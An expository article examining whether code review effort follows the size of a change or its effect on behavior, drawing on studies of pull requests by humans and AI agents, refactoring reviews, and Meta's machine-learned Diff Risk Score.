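# Whether review effort follows the size of a change or its effect on behavior

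## What counts as a change, its size, its effect and its review

In code review, engineers examine each other's changes to a program before those changes enter the shared codebase. It is a standard step in making both commercial and open-source software, and the companies that build AI models apply it to their own code. Those companies also change their products with little or no code, for example by rewriting the instructions a model receives or by training it on new examples. In each case, someone has to decide how closely to review the change before it ships. Two rough guides are how much the change edits and how much it alters what the system does. These often agree, but a large edit can leave behavior unchanged, and a small one can change it a great deal.

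### What a reviewer does

Reviewers examine a diff, the set of lines a proposed change adds, deletes or edits. A pull request is a diff that a developer submits for review before merging it into the main code. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025, describes the usual process. After the developer submits the change, one or more reviewers comment on the code's quality, function and design, and the developer revises the code or answers the comments. Once the reviewers are satisfied, they approve the change and the developer merges it. If problems remain, they ask for another round or pass the matter to someone more senior.

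Automated checks usually come before human review. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, recount how projects came to require that a program build correctly and pass its tests before a person looks at it. The reviewer then judges what the checks cannot settle, such as whether the design is sound, whether the change does what someone asked for, and how it will affect other parts of the system. A diff's length is visible at a glance, but its effect on the system is harder to see, because the diff shows which text changed and the reader must work out how the running program will differ. Reviewers often lack the reasons for a change and the context of its behavior, and Kamalı and colleagues call understanding that context reviewers' main challenge.

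Review appears to be worth the effort. In their survey, Yang and colleagues cite a finding that unreviewed changes are twice as likely as reviewed ones to introduce defects. However, the changes teams leave unreviewed may involve different kinds of work, so review may not account for the whole difference. They also describe manual inspection as mentally demanding and a common cause of delayed releases.

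### Why reviewer time is scarce

AI now writes most of the code at some leading labs, but people are still responsible for it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), citing the company's stock-market prospectus, reports that Claude's share of code contributions passed 90% in September. According to an amended prospectus quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

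The eightfold and forty-five-fold figures were measured one quarter apart against the same base year, so some of the gap may be real growth and some may come from counting differently. As Montoro points out, the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also does not give the share of generated code that reaches production without human rework. The earlier 80% figure covered only lines merged to production, while Anthropic said its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code. The company also warned that line counts measure quantity over quality, and that eightfold almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. This caveat is less reassuring for reviewers, who still have to read low-value lines.

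OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for every workday of human labor. It adds that the amount of code its teams generate is easy to gather but hard to interpret.

Human reading has not kept pace with the writing of code. Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung says that verification, review and security now slow down the team that makes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while writing code rarely does any more. In case studies of scientific software, OpenAI found that the constraint had moved to validating an agent's output, which still depends on human judgment.

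Automated reviewers do some of the review work, but people still have to decide where to spend their own review time. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat site. Kamalı and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers with AI assistance raise more low-severity issues without finding more high-severity defects, and that AI-generated contributions need more rounds of review than human-written ones.

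### Kinds of change and their size

An AI product consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it. A lab can change either, and each kind of change has its own usual measure of size.

| Kind of change | What the lab edits | Usual measures of size |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The software around the model, or the software that trains it | Lines, files |
| Settings | Values such as a limit, a default or an on-off switch | Number of values |
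| System prompt | Standing instructions the model receives before the user's messages | Lines, words, or tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) |
| Training data | Examples from which the model learns | Examples, tokens |
| Reward signals | Scores that tell the training process which answers to reinforce | Number of signals, or the shift in the importance of each |
| Weights | The learned numbers inside the model | Numbers altered, distance moved, or training compute (the calculation spent) |

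The size of a change is how much it edits, measured in whatever unit fits, such as lines of code or training examples. These units can't be converted into one another, so a change of ten lines can't be compared in size with a change of ten training examples. Counts in the same unit can also mislead, because a formatting tool may edit thousands of lines without altering what any of them does, and a training example may be a single sentence or a long document.

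One decision can also have several sizes, depending on where someone measures it, so calling a change "small" says little without naming the unit. If an engineer doubles the importance of one reward signal, the code changes by a single number on a single line, but the training run that follows may shift billions of weights. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, can likewise use few examples and change every weight in the model.

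Improvements to a model are also often made in pieces. In OpenAI's description of its own research, people design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and add the ideas that succeed to a core training run. Several of these steps produce separate diffs. A reviewer may see only one of them and can tell little from its length about what the finished model will do.

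### Behavioral effect

The behavioral effect of a change is how much it alters what the system does, weighted by how much the difference matters. One way to write this is

E = Σ p(x) · d(x) · w(x)

where the sum runs over the situations x that the system meets, p(x) is how often each occurs, d(x) is how far the new behavior departs from the old, and w(x) is how much a departure matters there. Nobody can compute the full sum for a real product. It is still useful for sorting cases. Rewording a button reaches every user but departs little from what was there, and the departure hardly matters. A fault in the way a system checks permissions may show itself in very few situations and still have a large effect, because w is so high in them. Refactoring, which restructures code with the aim of leaving its behavior unchanged, is an attempt to keep d at zero everywhere, however many lines it touches.

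Effect here includes benefit as well as harm. A successful new feature has a large effect on behavior, as it should, and the reviewer's job is to confirm that it changes only what it was meant to change.

### Three meanings of scrutiny

"More review" can mean more total effort, such as more hours spent, people involved, or comments written. It can also mean more effort per line, or refer to the set of checks a change must pass, such as automated tests, approval from a security specialist, or an evaluation suite (a fixed collection of tests of a model's abilities and conduct).

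Total review effort and effort per line can move in opposite directions as changes get larger. Suppose a reviewer spends 10 minutes on a 20-line diff and an hour on a 400-line diff. Total effort is six times as high for the larger diff, but effort per line falls from 30 seconds to 9. Whether the larger change appears to have received closer scrutiny therefore depends on which measure is used.

If total review effort grows as size raised to some power b, then effort per line varies as size to the power b − 1. When b is between 0 and 1, larger changes get more total effort but less effort per line. In the example, b is about 0.6.

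A team can choose the checks for a change without considering its size. Fung writes that on the Claude Code team, Claude handles style, bugs and tests, while people review where their expertise matters. Lawyers weigh legal risk, and domain experts review security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, the points where a system receives data or commands from a less trusted source. Under such a rule, a three-line edit at a trust boundary needs an expert, while three thousand lines of routine tests may not. The rule depends on the kind of change, which is probably a better proxy for effect than length is, but an imperfect one because many edits to sensitive code are harmless.

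### The two-part test

Two comparisons can help show whether review follows size or effect. The first is whether changes with larger behavioral effects get more review than other changes of the same size. The second is whether larger changes get more review than smaller ones with the same effect.

Review effort follows effect if it differs between changes of the same size with different effects, but not between changes of different sizes with the same effect. If the reverse is true, it follows size. If effort differs in both comparisons, it matters which difference is stronger. If it differs in neither, something else is influencing the reviewers, perhaps the author's reputation or an approaching deadline.

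The size of a change and its effect on behavior tend to rise together, so a test of whether review effort follows one must hold the other fixed. If reviewers went only by line count, and longer diffs also caused more faults, riskier changes would get more review on average even though the reviewers had not considered risk.

Timing also complicates the test. A reviewer can only forecast a change's effect, while a later analyst knows the outcome, which the review itself may have altered. When a careful reviewer finds a serious fault, the developer fixes it, and the change goes into the records as harmless. Counts of production incidents, the serious faults that reach a live service, therefore understate the danger of the changes that reviewers handled well. A fair test would use the effect that someone could have estimated from the diff as first submitted, but such estimates are much harder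 to get than line counts.

### Why size might still be a reasonable guide

A longer change has more places for faults. Suppose, as a simplification, that each line has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a fault. A 20-line diff then has about a 2% chance of containing a fault, and a 400-line diff about 33%. A team that knew nothing else about the two diffs would be right to spend more time on the longer one. Size also takes no effort to measure and is known before anyone reads the diff, whereas estimating effect uses some of the effort the team is trying to ration.

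The calculation leaves out how bad each fault would be. In ordinary software, the program's structure often limits the damage. For example, a line in the function that exports reports runs only when someone exports a report. A single wrong setting can still take down a whole service, but an experienced engineer often knows where the dangerous settings are and can trace which parts of the program depend on an edited line.

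Changes to a trained model are much less contained. The model processes the system prompt with every conversation the prompt covers, so one added sentence can affect every answer. It uses the same weights for unrelated requests, so training on one subject can shift its answers on another. Many such edits surely have almost no effect, but reviewers can't reliably identify them by their length or by reading them carefully, because no one can trace a training example through billions of weights to the answers it will influence. Reviewers have to run the changed model on a wide range of requests and compare its behavior with the old model's, which takes about as much work for a one-line edit as for a thousand-line one.

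## Whether reviewers spend more effort on larger code changes

Larger code changes generally draw more comments and reviews than smaller ones. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) examined 33,707 pull requests that AI coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin, submitted to 2,807 software projects. They measured effort as the number of reviews plus the number of comments, including messages from bots. When they left out bot messages, 99% of pull requests kept the same label, high effort or not. The measure is rough because a one-word approval counts as much as a page of objections.

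Review effort had a correlation of about 0.6 with the size of the change, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, squaring it shows that size accounts for about 36% of the variation in effort.

Dao and colleagues also tested whether size could predict, before review began, which pull requests would fall in the fifth requiring the most review effort. They scored each predictor by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only the number of changed lines scored 0.93 when they trained it on earlier pull requests and tested it on later ones, but 0.65 when they tested it on repositories absent from the training data.

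A ranking by length barely depends on training, because longer changes rank highest whatever the training data. The drop therefore probably reflects a different mix of pull requests in the second test. Codex wrote 21,799 of the pull requests, and 43% of its submissions merged almost immediately, compared with 1% of Devin's and 0.1% of GitHub Copilot's. If an agent whose work merges without discussion also tends to write shorter changes, size will look like a strong predictor of effort even where reviewers ignore it. The lower score is probably the better estimate of how well size predicts review effort in an unfamiliar project.

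A fuller model, which added features such as file types and description length, scored 0.96 on later pull requests and 0.83 on unseen repositories. The researchers also ran it separately on pull requests of similar size. Of the later pull requests, 1,699 changed fewer than 51 lines. When the model ranked these by expected effort, only 3.5% of the top fifth, or about a dozen, were high-effort. The ranking was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.96, so probably few high-effort pull requests ranked below the top fifth. This suggests that fewer than 1% of small pull requests drew high effort. Among pull requests that changed 124 to 324 lines, half of the top fifth were high-effort.

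In that larger group, 33% of the changes ranked in the top fifth by size alone proved high-effort, compared with 50% for the fuller model. Something besides length evidently matters, even among changes of broadly similar length. However, the fuller model's extra features mostly describe a change's form, and none measures how much the change alters the program's behavior.

About 28% of the pull requests merged within a minute, and only 7.1% of these touched critical configuration files, compared with 18.4% of the others. The instant merges were also smaller, with a median of 68 changed lines compared with 104. People may well slow down for sensitive files, but this is weak evidence that effect matters, because larger changes are also more likely to touch any given file and the researchers did not compare instant and slower merges of equal size. Some developers may also have checked an agent's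 work before it became a pull request, and that effort would not appear in the public record.

Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, used the same collection of agent pull requests and added human ones. They tried to predict the number of comments from what a maintainer could see when a pull request opened, including its size, its description, and the project's popularity. Together, these explained 20% of the variation in comments. This is less than the 36% implied by the correlation with size in Dao and colleagues' study, but that study also counted formal reviews and bot messages, while Pansuriya and colleagues counted only comments they could reliably link to a pull request.

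Size was more useful for predicting review effort than for predicting whether a project would accept the change. The lengths of the description and title ranked above most measures of size for predicting acceptance, while lines added, lines deleted and files touched were more prominent for predicting effort. Pansuriya and colleagues point out that a large change may need little discussion if it follows an established pattern, while a small one may raise hard questions about design or correctness. One would expect this if a change's effect on behavior influenced review alongside its size, but they did not measure effect.

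### Waiting time and attention

Size has a much weaker link with time to merge, which is how long a pull request takes to be merged after it is opened. In *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) collected 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects in ten programming languages. They ranked the pull requests by size and by time to merge, and found a correlation of 0.26 between the two rankings. They concluded that size and time to merge are unrelated, and that developers can't expect their work to merge faster if they split it into smaller pieces.

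"Unrelated" slightly overstates the result. The correlation was positive in all ten languages, from 0.20 for TypeScript to 0.37 for Python, and in all eight projects checked on two other review tools, Gerrit and Phabricator, where it ranged from 0.13 to 0.30. A correlation this consistent is probably not due to chance, but it is too weak to be of much practical use to a developer in a hurry.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different method. It uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that a pull request that is still open will merge at any given moment. Among pull requests that GitHub's Copilot had not reviewed, each 2.7-fold increase in added lines was associated with a 9.6% lower chance. If that rate holds across the range, a pull request that adds 1,000 lines is about 37% less likely to merge at any given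 moment than one that adds 10, which is a modest delay for a hundredfold difference in size.

Time to merge is a poor measure of reviewers' attention because it includes more than the time they spend reviewing. A pull request may wait over a weekend before anyone opens it, or sit for days while its author rewrites part of it. Automated tests take time to run, and an approved change may wait for someone to merge it. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023) distinguishes time to first response, time to acceptance and time to merge. All three measure elapsed time rather than the time a reviewer spent reading.

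*An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required* (Kansab, Sayagh and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from GitLab, another platform for sharing and reviewing code. One change of two lines took more than three months to merge, while another of 4,370 lines took four hours. That difference in time is clearly not a measure of how much thought each change received. Across the study's roughly 23,600 proposed changes, the number of lines rewritten during review was unrelated to how long review took or how many people joined in. So a long wait, many participants and a lot of rework, all reasonable signs of a demanding review, often don't occur together.

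Pull requests that draw more comments can also merge sooner. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones, yet agents' pull requests merged sooner. Pansuriya and colleagues also found slightly more discussion on agents' pull requests, but those took longer to merge. The conflicting results suggest that waiting time depends heavily on which projects and agents a study includes.

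Google's records from before AI agents show a clearer relation between size and waiting. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analyzed logs of about 9 million reviewed changes from January 2014 to July 2016. The median wait for first feedback was less than an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. The difference may partly reflect longer reading, but reviewers may also have put off large changes until they had enough time, in which case the longest waits came before they started reading.

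The Google study also estimated active reviewing time, which few others have done. Google's review tool logs when someone opens a change, views a diff or writes a comment, and the researchers grouped these actions into sessions. The median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing and reviewed about four changes, or very roughly 40 minutes per change. The whole process took a median of just under four hours, so most of that time was probably waiting. The study reported active time per developer and not by size of change, so it can't show whether large changes got more active time.

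*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of significant lines per human-submitted diff rose by 105.9% in a year, while the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell. However, developers were also submitting 51% more diffs each, so longer queues could explain the delay without any change in how closely reviewers read each diff.

### Effort per line

At Google, the number of reviewers hardly grew with the size of a change. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer, and even very large changes averaged fewer than two. The number of comments did increase with size, peaking at 12.5 per change at about 1,250 lines, or one comment for every 100 lines.

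The average number of comments fell for changes above 1,250 lines. Sadowski and colleagues explain that changes this large often contain automatically generated code or big deletions. Reviewers seem to have considered the content of these lines and recognized that they needed less discussion. In its guidance, Google strongly encourages small changes but similarly exempts large deletions and automated refactoring.

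A study at Cisco Systems that ended in 2006 is often cited for the claim that reviewers examine larger changes less closely. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes how 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months, completing 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines. The number of defects they found per thousand lines fell sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines. The article recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 500 lines an hour, and for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes.

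Smart Bear, the company that made the review software Cisco used, carried out the analysis and had an interest in showing that structured, tool-based review works. The article refers readers to a separate book for its statistical methods. The study measured defects found per line, which depends both on how hard reviewers look and on how many defects are there. If the largest reviews contained a lot of copied, generated or lightly edited code, even careful reviewers would have found fewer defects per line in them. Because the study didn't separate these two factors, its evidence about effort per line is only suggestive.

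The Cisco figures also give a reason to doubt that effort closely follows the size of a change. Reviewers who set their own pace worked at widely varying speeds even when the authors, reviewers, files and size of review were similar, so the number of lines doesn't explain those differences.

Dos Santos and Nunes later studied 8,329 reviews from a company building an operating system for network equipment (*Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development*, 2018). As changes grew, reviewers made fewer comments per 100 lines, though this rate stopped falling noticeably beyond about 600 lines. A smaller share of invited reviewers also took part as changes grew.

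Larger changes took longer to review, but review time grew much more slowly than size. Changes of 601 to 800 lines took twice as long on average as changes of 61 to 80 lines, so the time per line fell by about four-fifths. These figures measure calendar time in days, so they have the same weakness as time to merge.

Some of the fall in comments per line occurs because Dos Santos and Nunes counted each vote as a comment. A single approval counts as 20 comments per 100 lines on a 5-line change, but only 0.2 on a 500-line change. The smallest changes would therefore have high comment rates even if reviewers wrote nothing. The fall in participation doesn't have this problem, so it is probably stronger evidence that large changes discourage reviewers.

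Even if reviewers do spend fewer minutes per line on larger changes, they may still read them just as carefully. Every review takes some fixed time for tasks such as opening the change and working out what it is for. A company study of an AI review assistant, *DeputyDev* (2025), found that this overhead affects small pull requests more and raises their review time per line. The earlier example, with 10 minutes for 20 lines and an hour for 400, would fit a reviewer who needs about 7 minutes to get started and then reads every line of both changes with equal care, at 8 seconds per line.

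The quality of comments also seems to fall as changes grow, which the fixed effort each review takes can't explain. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding by Bosu and colleagues that the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files. Very small pull requests have problems too. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) relates pull request size to the chance of undetected bugs, and suggests that mid-sized pull requests may give reviewers enough context without overloading them. It advises against any universal target, such as ten files.

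Developers tolerate much larger reviews than the Cisco study recommends. Kudrjavets and Rastogi surveyed 75 practitioners, most with more than ten years' experience, and the median answer for the largest acceptable review was 800 lines. At the Cisco study's upper limit of 500 lines an hour, a review that size would take more than an hour and a half.

Davila and Nunes (2021) analyzed 139 papers in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* and concluded that small changes may be more likely to attract reviewers. Their conclusion about size relies on a study by dos Santos and Nunes, which measured the proportion of invited people who took part. By that measure, a large change reviewed by three of six invited people has lower participation than a small one reviewed by two of two, even though it has more reviewers. The finding is therefore compatible with Google's finding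 that larger changes had slightly more reviewers on average.

Davila and Nunes cite one study that found changes with more lines were more likely to receive comments, and another, by dos Santos and Nunes, that found fewer comments per line in larger changes. These results are compatible because the total number of comments can rise even as the number per line falls. The evidence suggests that reviewers spend more total effort on larger changes but less per line, although no study directly measured review time.

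### Refactoring as a test case

Refactoring aims to leave behavior unchanged, so it is the closest thing to a direct test of whether review effort follows a change's effect. If reviewers went by intended effect alone, they would spend little time on it. *Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes* (AlOmar et al., 2022) compared 5,505 refactoring changes with 5,505 randomly chosen others in OpenStack, a large open-source project for running cloud computing services. The researchers identified refactoring changes by searching for the word in both the title and the description, then removed false matches by hand.

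The refactoring changes received more review on every measure. The table gives the average for each group, with the median in brackets.

| Measure | Refactoring | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 5.65 (4) | 4.45 (3) |
| Comments | 20.87 (9) | 13.05 (6) |
| Comments on specific lines | 6.61 (0) | 3.26 (0) |
| Revisions | 4.79 (3) | 3.19 (2) |
| Files changed | 5.98 (3) | 3.69 (1) |
| Lines added and deleted | 367.63 (114) | 201.58 (11) |

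Reviews of refactoring also lasted about 26% longer on average, and the median review lasted more than twice as long. The differences in reviewers, total comments, revisions and duration were statistically significant but small by the usual standards. The largest difference by far was in the number of lines, with the typical refactoring change about ten times as long as the typical other change.

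The extra comments may therefore be a response to size rather than to refactoring itself. Refactoring changes had 1.60 times as many comments on average and touched 1.62 times as many files, so both groups had about 3.5 comments per file. The medians were 9 comments and 3 files for refactoring changes, against 6 comments and 1 file for other changes, which suggests that refactoring received less scrutiny for its size. Comparing averages and medians this way is a crude adjustment for size, though, and a proper one would compare individual changes with the same number of lines and files.

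The line counts also need careful interpretation. AlOmar and colleagues describe them as lines added and deleted between revisions, so they include rewriting that reviewers asked for. Larger changes can require more demanding reviews, but a demanding review can also increase the measured size of a change. Adjusting for these counts would therefore remove some of the review effort an analyst was trying to measure. It would be better to compare changes by their size when first submitted.

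The study also gives some evidence that size is not the whole explanation. The researchers found no significant correlation between the number of files and the length of the review, but reviews with more comments and revisions tended to be longer. How the discussion went appears to have mattered more than the number of files.

Another difficulty is that many of the refactoring changes probably altered behavior. Developers often combine refactoring with bug fixes or new features, and AlOmar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't treat their sample as pure refactoring. To learn why the reviews took so long, they read the discussions of 384 refactoring changes with especially long reviews. In one, a reviewer objected that the change affected behavior and that "describing it as refactoring is misleading" because this made it seem less risky than it was. Other reviewers asked developers to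 separate refactoring from the rest of their work, or to write tests before restructuring anything.

These requests show why reviewers might spend a lot of time on a change that turns out to have no effect on behavior. They don't know this until they have checked. Moving a function can break another part of the program that depends on it, and existing tests may not cover that part. A reviewer who spends an hour confirming that behavior hasn't changed may be sensibly basing effort on the change's possible effect. The OpenStack comparison can't distinguish this reviewer from one who spent an hour because the diff was long.

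Reviewers also weren't working for all of the extra time. AlOmar and colleagues attribute some slow reviews to forgotten requests and to changes that sat for days or months after one reviewer had approved them. They chose these 384 reviews because they were long, so the reasons may not apply to ordinary refactoring. The way they selected the whole sample probably matters too, because a developer who writes "refactor" in both the title and the description is likely announcing a substantial piece of work, while someone who renames one variable may not use the word at all.

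In the study, changes described as refactoring did not receive a lighter review. This agrees with other research cited by AlOmar and colleagues: an industrial study at Xerox in which refactoring took longer to review, and an analysis of GitHub projects in which pull requests that led to refactoring took longer to merge. These findings are evidence against the simple view that reviewers put less effort into a change when its stated purpose involves no new behavior.

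Google exempts automated refactoring from its advice to keep changes small, probably because the results are predictable. If a well-tested tool renames a function in a thousand places, a reviewer can check the rule it followed and a few examples, whereas a person restructuring a module by hand may make a different mistake in each edit. Both changes are large and neither is intended to affect behavior, so if reviewers do treat them differently, the reason can't be size or intended effect.

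### Effort at equal size

None of these studies compares review effort with effect on behavior among changes of equal size. Dao and colleagues grouped pull requests by size but had no measure of effect. AlOmar and colleagues had a rough label for intended effect but did not match the two groups by size. The Google and Cisco studies recorded a lot about the amount of code and its reviews, but not how much each change altered the product.

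A file's past defects are one possible proxy for a change's effect on behavior, since a file that has caused trouble before may be risky to change. Davila and Nunes cite research in which such files received shorter discussions and fewer rounds of review than other files, and reviewers read them faster, in lines per hour. Reviewers may have failed to direct their effort toward risk, or the files may have had more defects because people had always reviewed them quickly. Past defects are also weak evidence of what a particular edit will do, because correcting a comment in a defect-prone file has no effect on the program.

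Reviewers may also want to concentrate on the most important changes but be unable to find them. In a survey described in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), 37.7% of reviewers reported difficulty judging the overall impact of a change that covered several files, and 30.9% reported difficulty dividing their attention among files, especially identifying the ones that contained the critical logic. If reviewers can't tell which changes are most important, their effort could follow size simply because size is easier to see.

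A direct test would compare pairs of changes that had the same number of lines and files when first submitted but different likely effects on behavior. Experts who didn't know how the reviews had gone could estimate those effects from the original diffs, and activity logs like Google's could show how long each reviewer spent. The OpenStack records could support a weaker version that matches each pure refactoring change to a functional change of the same initial size. Without such a comparison, a three-line edit to a permission check counts the same as a three-line edit to a help page, even though the permission edit could affect behavior much more.

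## How Meta directs review by predicted risk

Meta bases part of its code review on the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learned model that predicts how likely each diff is to cause a production incident. A diff with a high score may need an extra reviewer, and some diffs with low scores reach the live service without anyone reading them. Meta's records show what happens when a company tries to steer review effort, whereas studies of comments and waiting times show where reviewers put their effort when they decide for themselves.

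### Predicting faults one change at a time

The score builds on just-in-time defect prediction, which estimates, when a developer submits a change, the chance that it introduces a fault. Older methods made predictions for whole files, modules or releases, which, according to *KG-Commit* (2026), delayed feedback and left developers with large amounts of code to inspect. In 2000, Mockus and Weiss proposed predicting faults for each change. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) notes that this allows smaller, more targeted reviews.

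A predictor of this kind learns from a project's history. Researchers label past changes as faulty or clean, describe each one with numbers, and fit a model that relates the numbers to the labels. *Raise or Check?* (2026) describes a representative set of 14 measures that Kamei and colleagues devised. They cover the size of a change, how widely it spreads across files, whether it fixes a defect, the history of the code it touches, and the developer's experience, but they capture very little of what the new code does.

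### The case for size

Size is among the strongest predictors in this research, which is the best argument for letting the length of a change decide how much review it gets. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) summarize earlier work by Kamei and colleagues in which the size and complexity of a change predicted defects best. Yu, Cogo and colleagues also call size the primary contributor in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) describes LApredict, a widely cited predictor that focuses on the number of added lines. A more complex model is worth building only if it clearly outperforms a line count.

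Whether size is a good guide depends on whether a team wants to find more faults per change or more faults per line. If each line has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault, as in the earlier example, a team that can inspect only one diff should choose the 400-line one (a 33% chance of a fault) over the 20-line one (2%).

However, reviewers' time limits how many lines they can read more than how many diffs they can open. In the time it takes to read 400 lines, a team could read the long diff or twenty of the short ones. Either choice covers 0.4 faults on average, so the long diff has no advantage. If the team counts faulty diffs instead, the short ones average 0.40 and the long one 0.33, because a long diff with three faults still counts as one faulty diff.

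Some researchers therefore score predictors on the assumption that reviewers will read only a fixed amount of code. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) sets the limit at 20% of all lines and measures how many of the faulty lines a model finds within it. Under such a limit, starting with the smallest changes can make sense. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) describes simple predictors that do this by ranking changes by the reciprocal of a measure such as size.

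A long diff is thus more likely to contain a defect, but reviewers won't necessarily find more defects in an hour on it than in an hour on short diffs. Both targets count a misspelled label and a leaked password as one defect each.

### Evidence from Prime Video

Kurup and colleagues tested size against other predictors at Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, which blocks all software changes during major live events. They wanted to know which changes were safe enough to allow. They used engineers' incident reports to identify 149 commits (saved sets of changes) that had caused an incident, and compared them with 2,831 that had not.

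The researchers described each commit with 28 features in three groups. The first measured the edit, including the lines added and deleted. The second measured the code in the affected files, including its complexity, and the third covered the type of change and breaches of coding style. The researchers then trained the model with some groups left out, which is called an ablation. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged commits that were risky with the share of risky commits that the model flagged. A perfect model scores 1.

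| Features available to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.846 |
| All except the size of the edit | 0.848 |
| Measures of the affected code only | 0.809 |
| Type of change and style breaches only | 0.743 |
| Size of the edit only | 0.565 |

The features measuring the size of a change were the weakest group on their own, and they added nothing once the model had the other features. Kurup and colleagues conclude that size is a noisy guide to risk and that structural complexity is a much better guide.

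The researchers averaged each commit's measurements across the files it touched, which probably made size look like a worse predictor than it is. A commit that added 100 lines to each of ten files would look much like one that added 100 lines to a single file, apart from the count of files. The measures of the affected code also include its number of lines, so the comparison is not purely between size and complexity. Still, it suggests that the location of an edit matters more than its length.

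The sample of risky commits is small, and the researchers split the data at random instead of by date. The model could therefore learn from commits made after the ones it was tested on, which would not be possible in actual use.

### How Meta calculates the score

Meta developed the score to relax its code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when engineers could not ship changes. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), release engineers originally decided when to freeze code. Later, experts listed sensitive parts of the codebase, and Meta froze every diff that touched them, including diffs that only edited a comment.

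Meta then adopted a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Its designers chose around a dozen features from almost 100 candidates. These features included the number of lines changed relative to the size of the file, the number of files, the author's experience, and whether the files had been involved in an earlier incident. The formula didn't take the content of the code into account, so it might still flag a harmless edit to a code comment in a file involved in an earlier incident.

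To use the content of a diff as well, Abreu and colleagues trained language models in these steps:

1. Meta's experts investigate each incident and identify its trigger. A diff that caused an incident gets the label 1, and other diffs get 0.
2. The researchers gathered 855,282 diffs from January 2022 to early May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. Because incidents are so rare, they resampled the data to give the model five harmless diffs for every harmful one.
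3. They started with models that already knew Meta's code. One of them, iDiffLlama-13B, had also trained on past diffs.
4. They fine-tuned each model on the title of a diff, its test plan (the author's account of how they tested it) and the changed code, followed by the label. The model learned to predict the label from the rest.
5. When a new diff arrives, the model calculates the probability that the next token is 1, and this probability is the risk score.
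6. Meta ranks the score against those of other diffs to get a percentile. A diff above the 95th percentile is among the riskiest 5%.

Percentiles let Meta choose how much review work to create, since a 5% threshold always selects about one diff in twenty. But they measure only relative risk, so if AI-written code made every diff twice as risky and Meta kept the ranking up to date, the same share would still cross the threshold.

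Meta's labels are better than those in most of this research because its experts trace each incident by hand, whereas nearly all published studies infer which change was faulty from a later bug fix. Meta's definition of an incident also reflects seriousness. It covers failures of a product's core functions with no workaround, numerous critical customer reports of the same issue, and important problems with privacy, security, pricing or billing. Predicting incidents is therefore closer to predicting behavioral effect than predicting defects is. It is still incomplete, because it doesn't distinguish a brief outage from a catastrophic one and leaves out beneficial effects.

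### How many incidents the score catches

Abreu and colleagues tested the models on 181,052 later diffs, from July to early October 2023, of which 305 had caused incidents. The table shows the share of those incidents Meta would have caught by holding back the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs. Meta used these levels for weekends, periods of moderate caution and periods of high caution, respectively.

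| Method of ranking | Riskiest 5% | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression (baseline) | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, an older type of language model | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, without fine-tuning on incidents | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned on incidents | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, without fine-tuning on incidents | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
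| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned on incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

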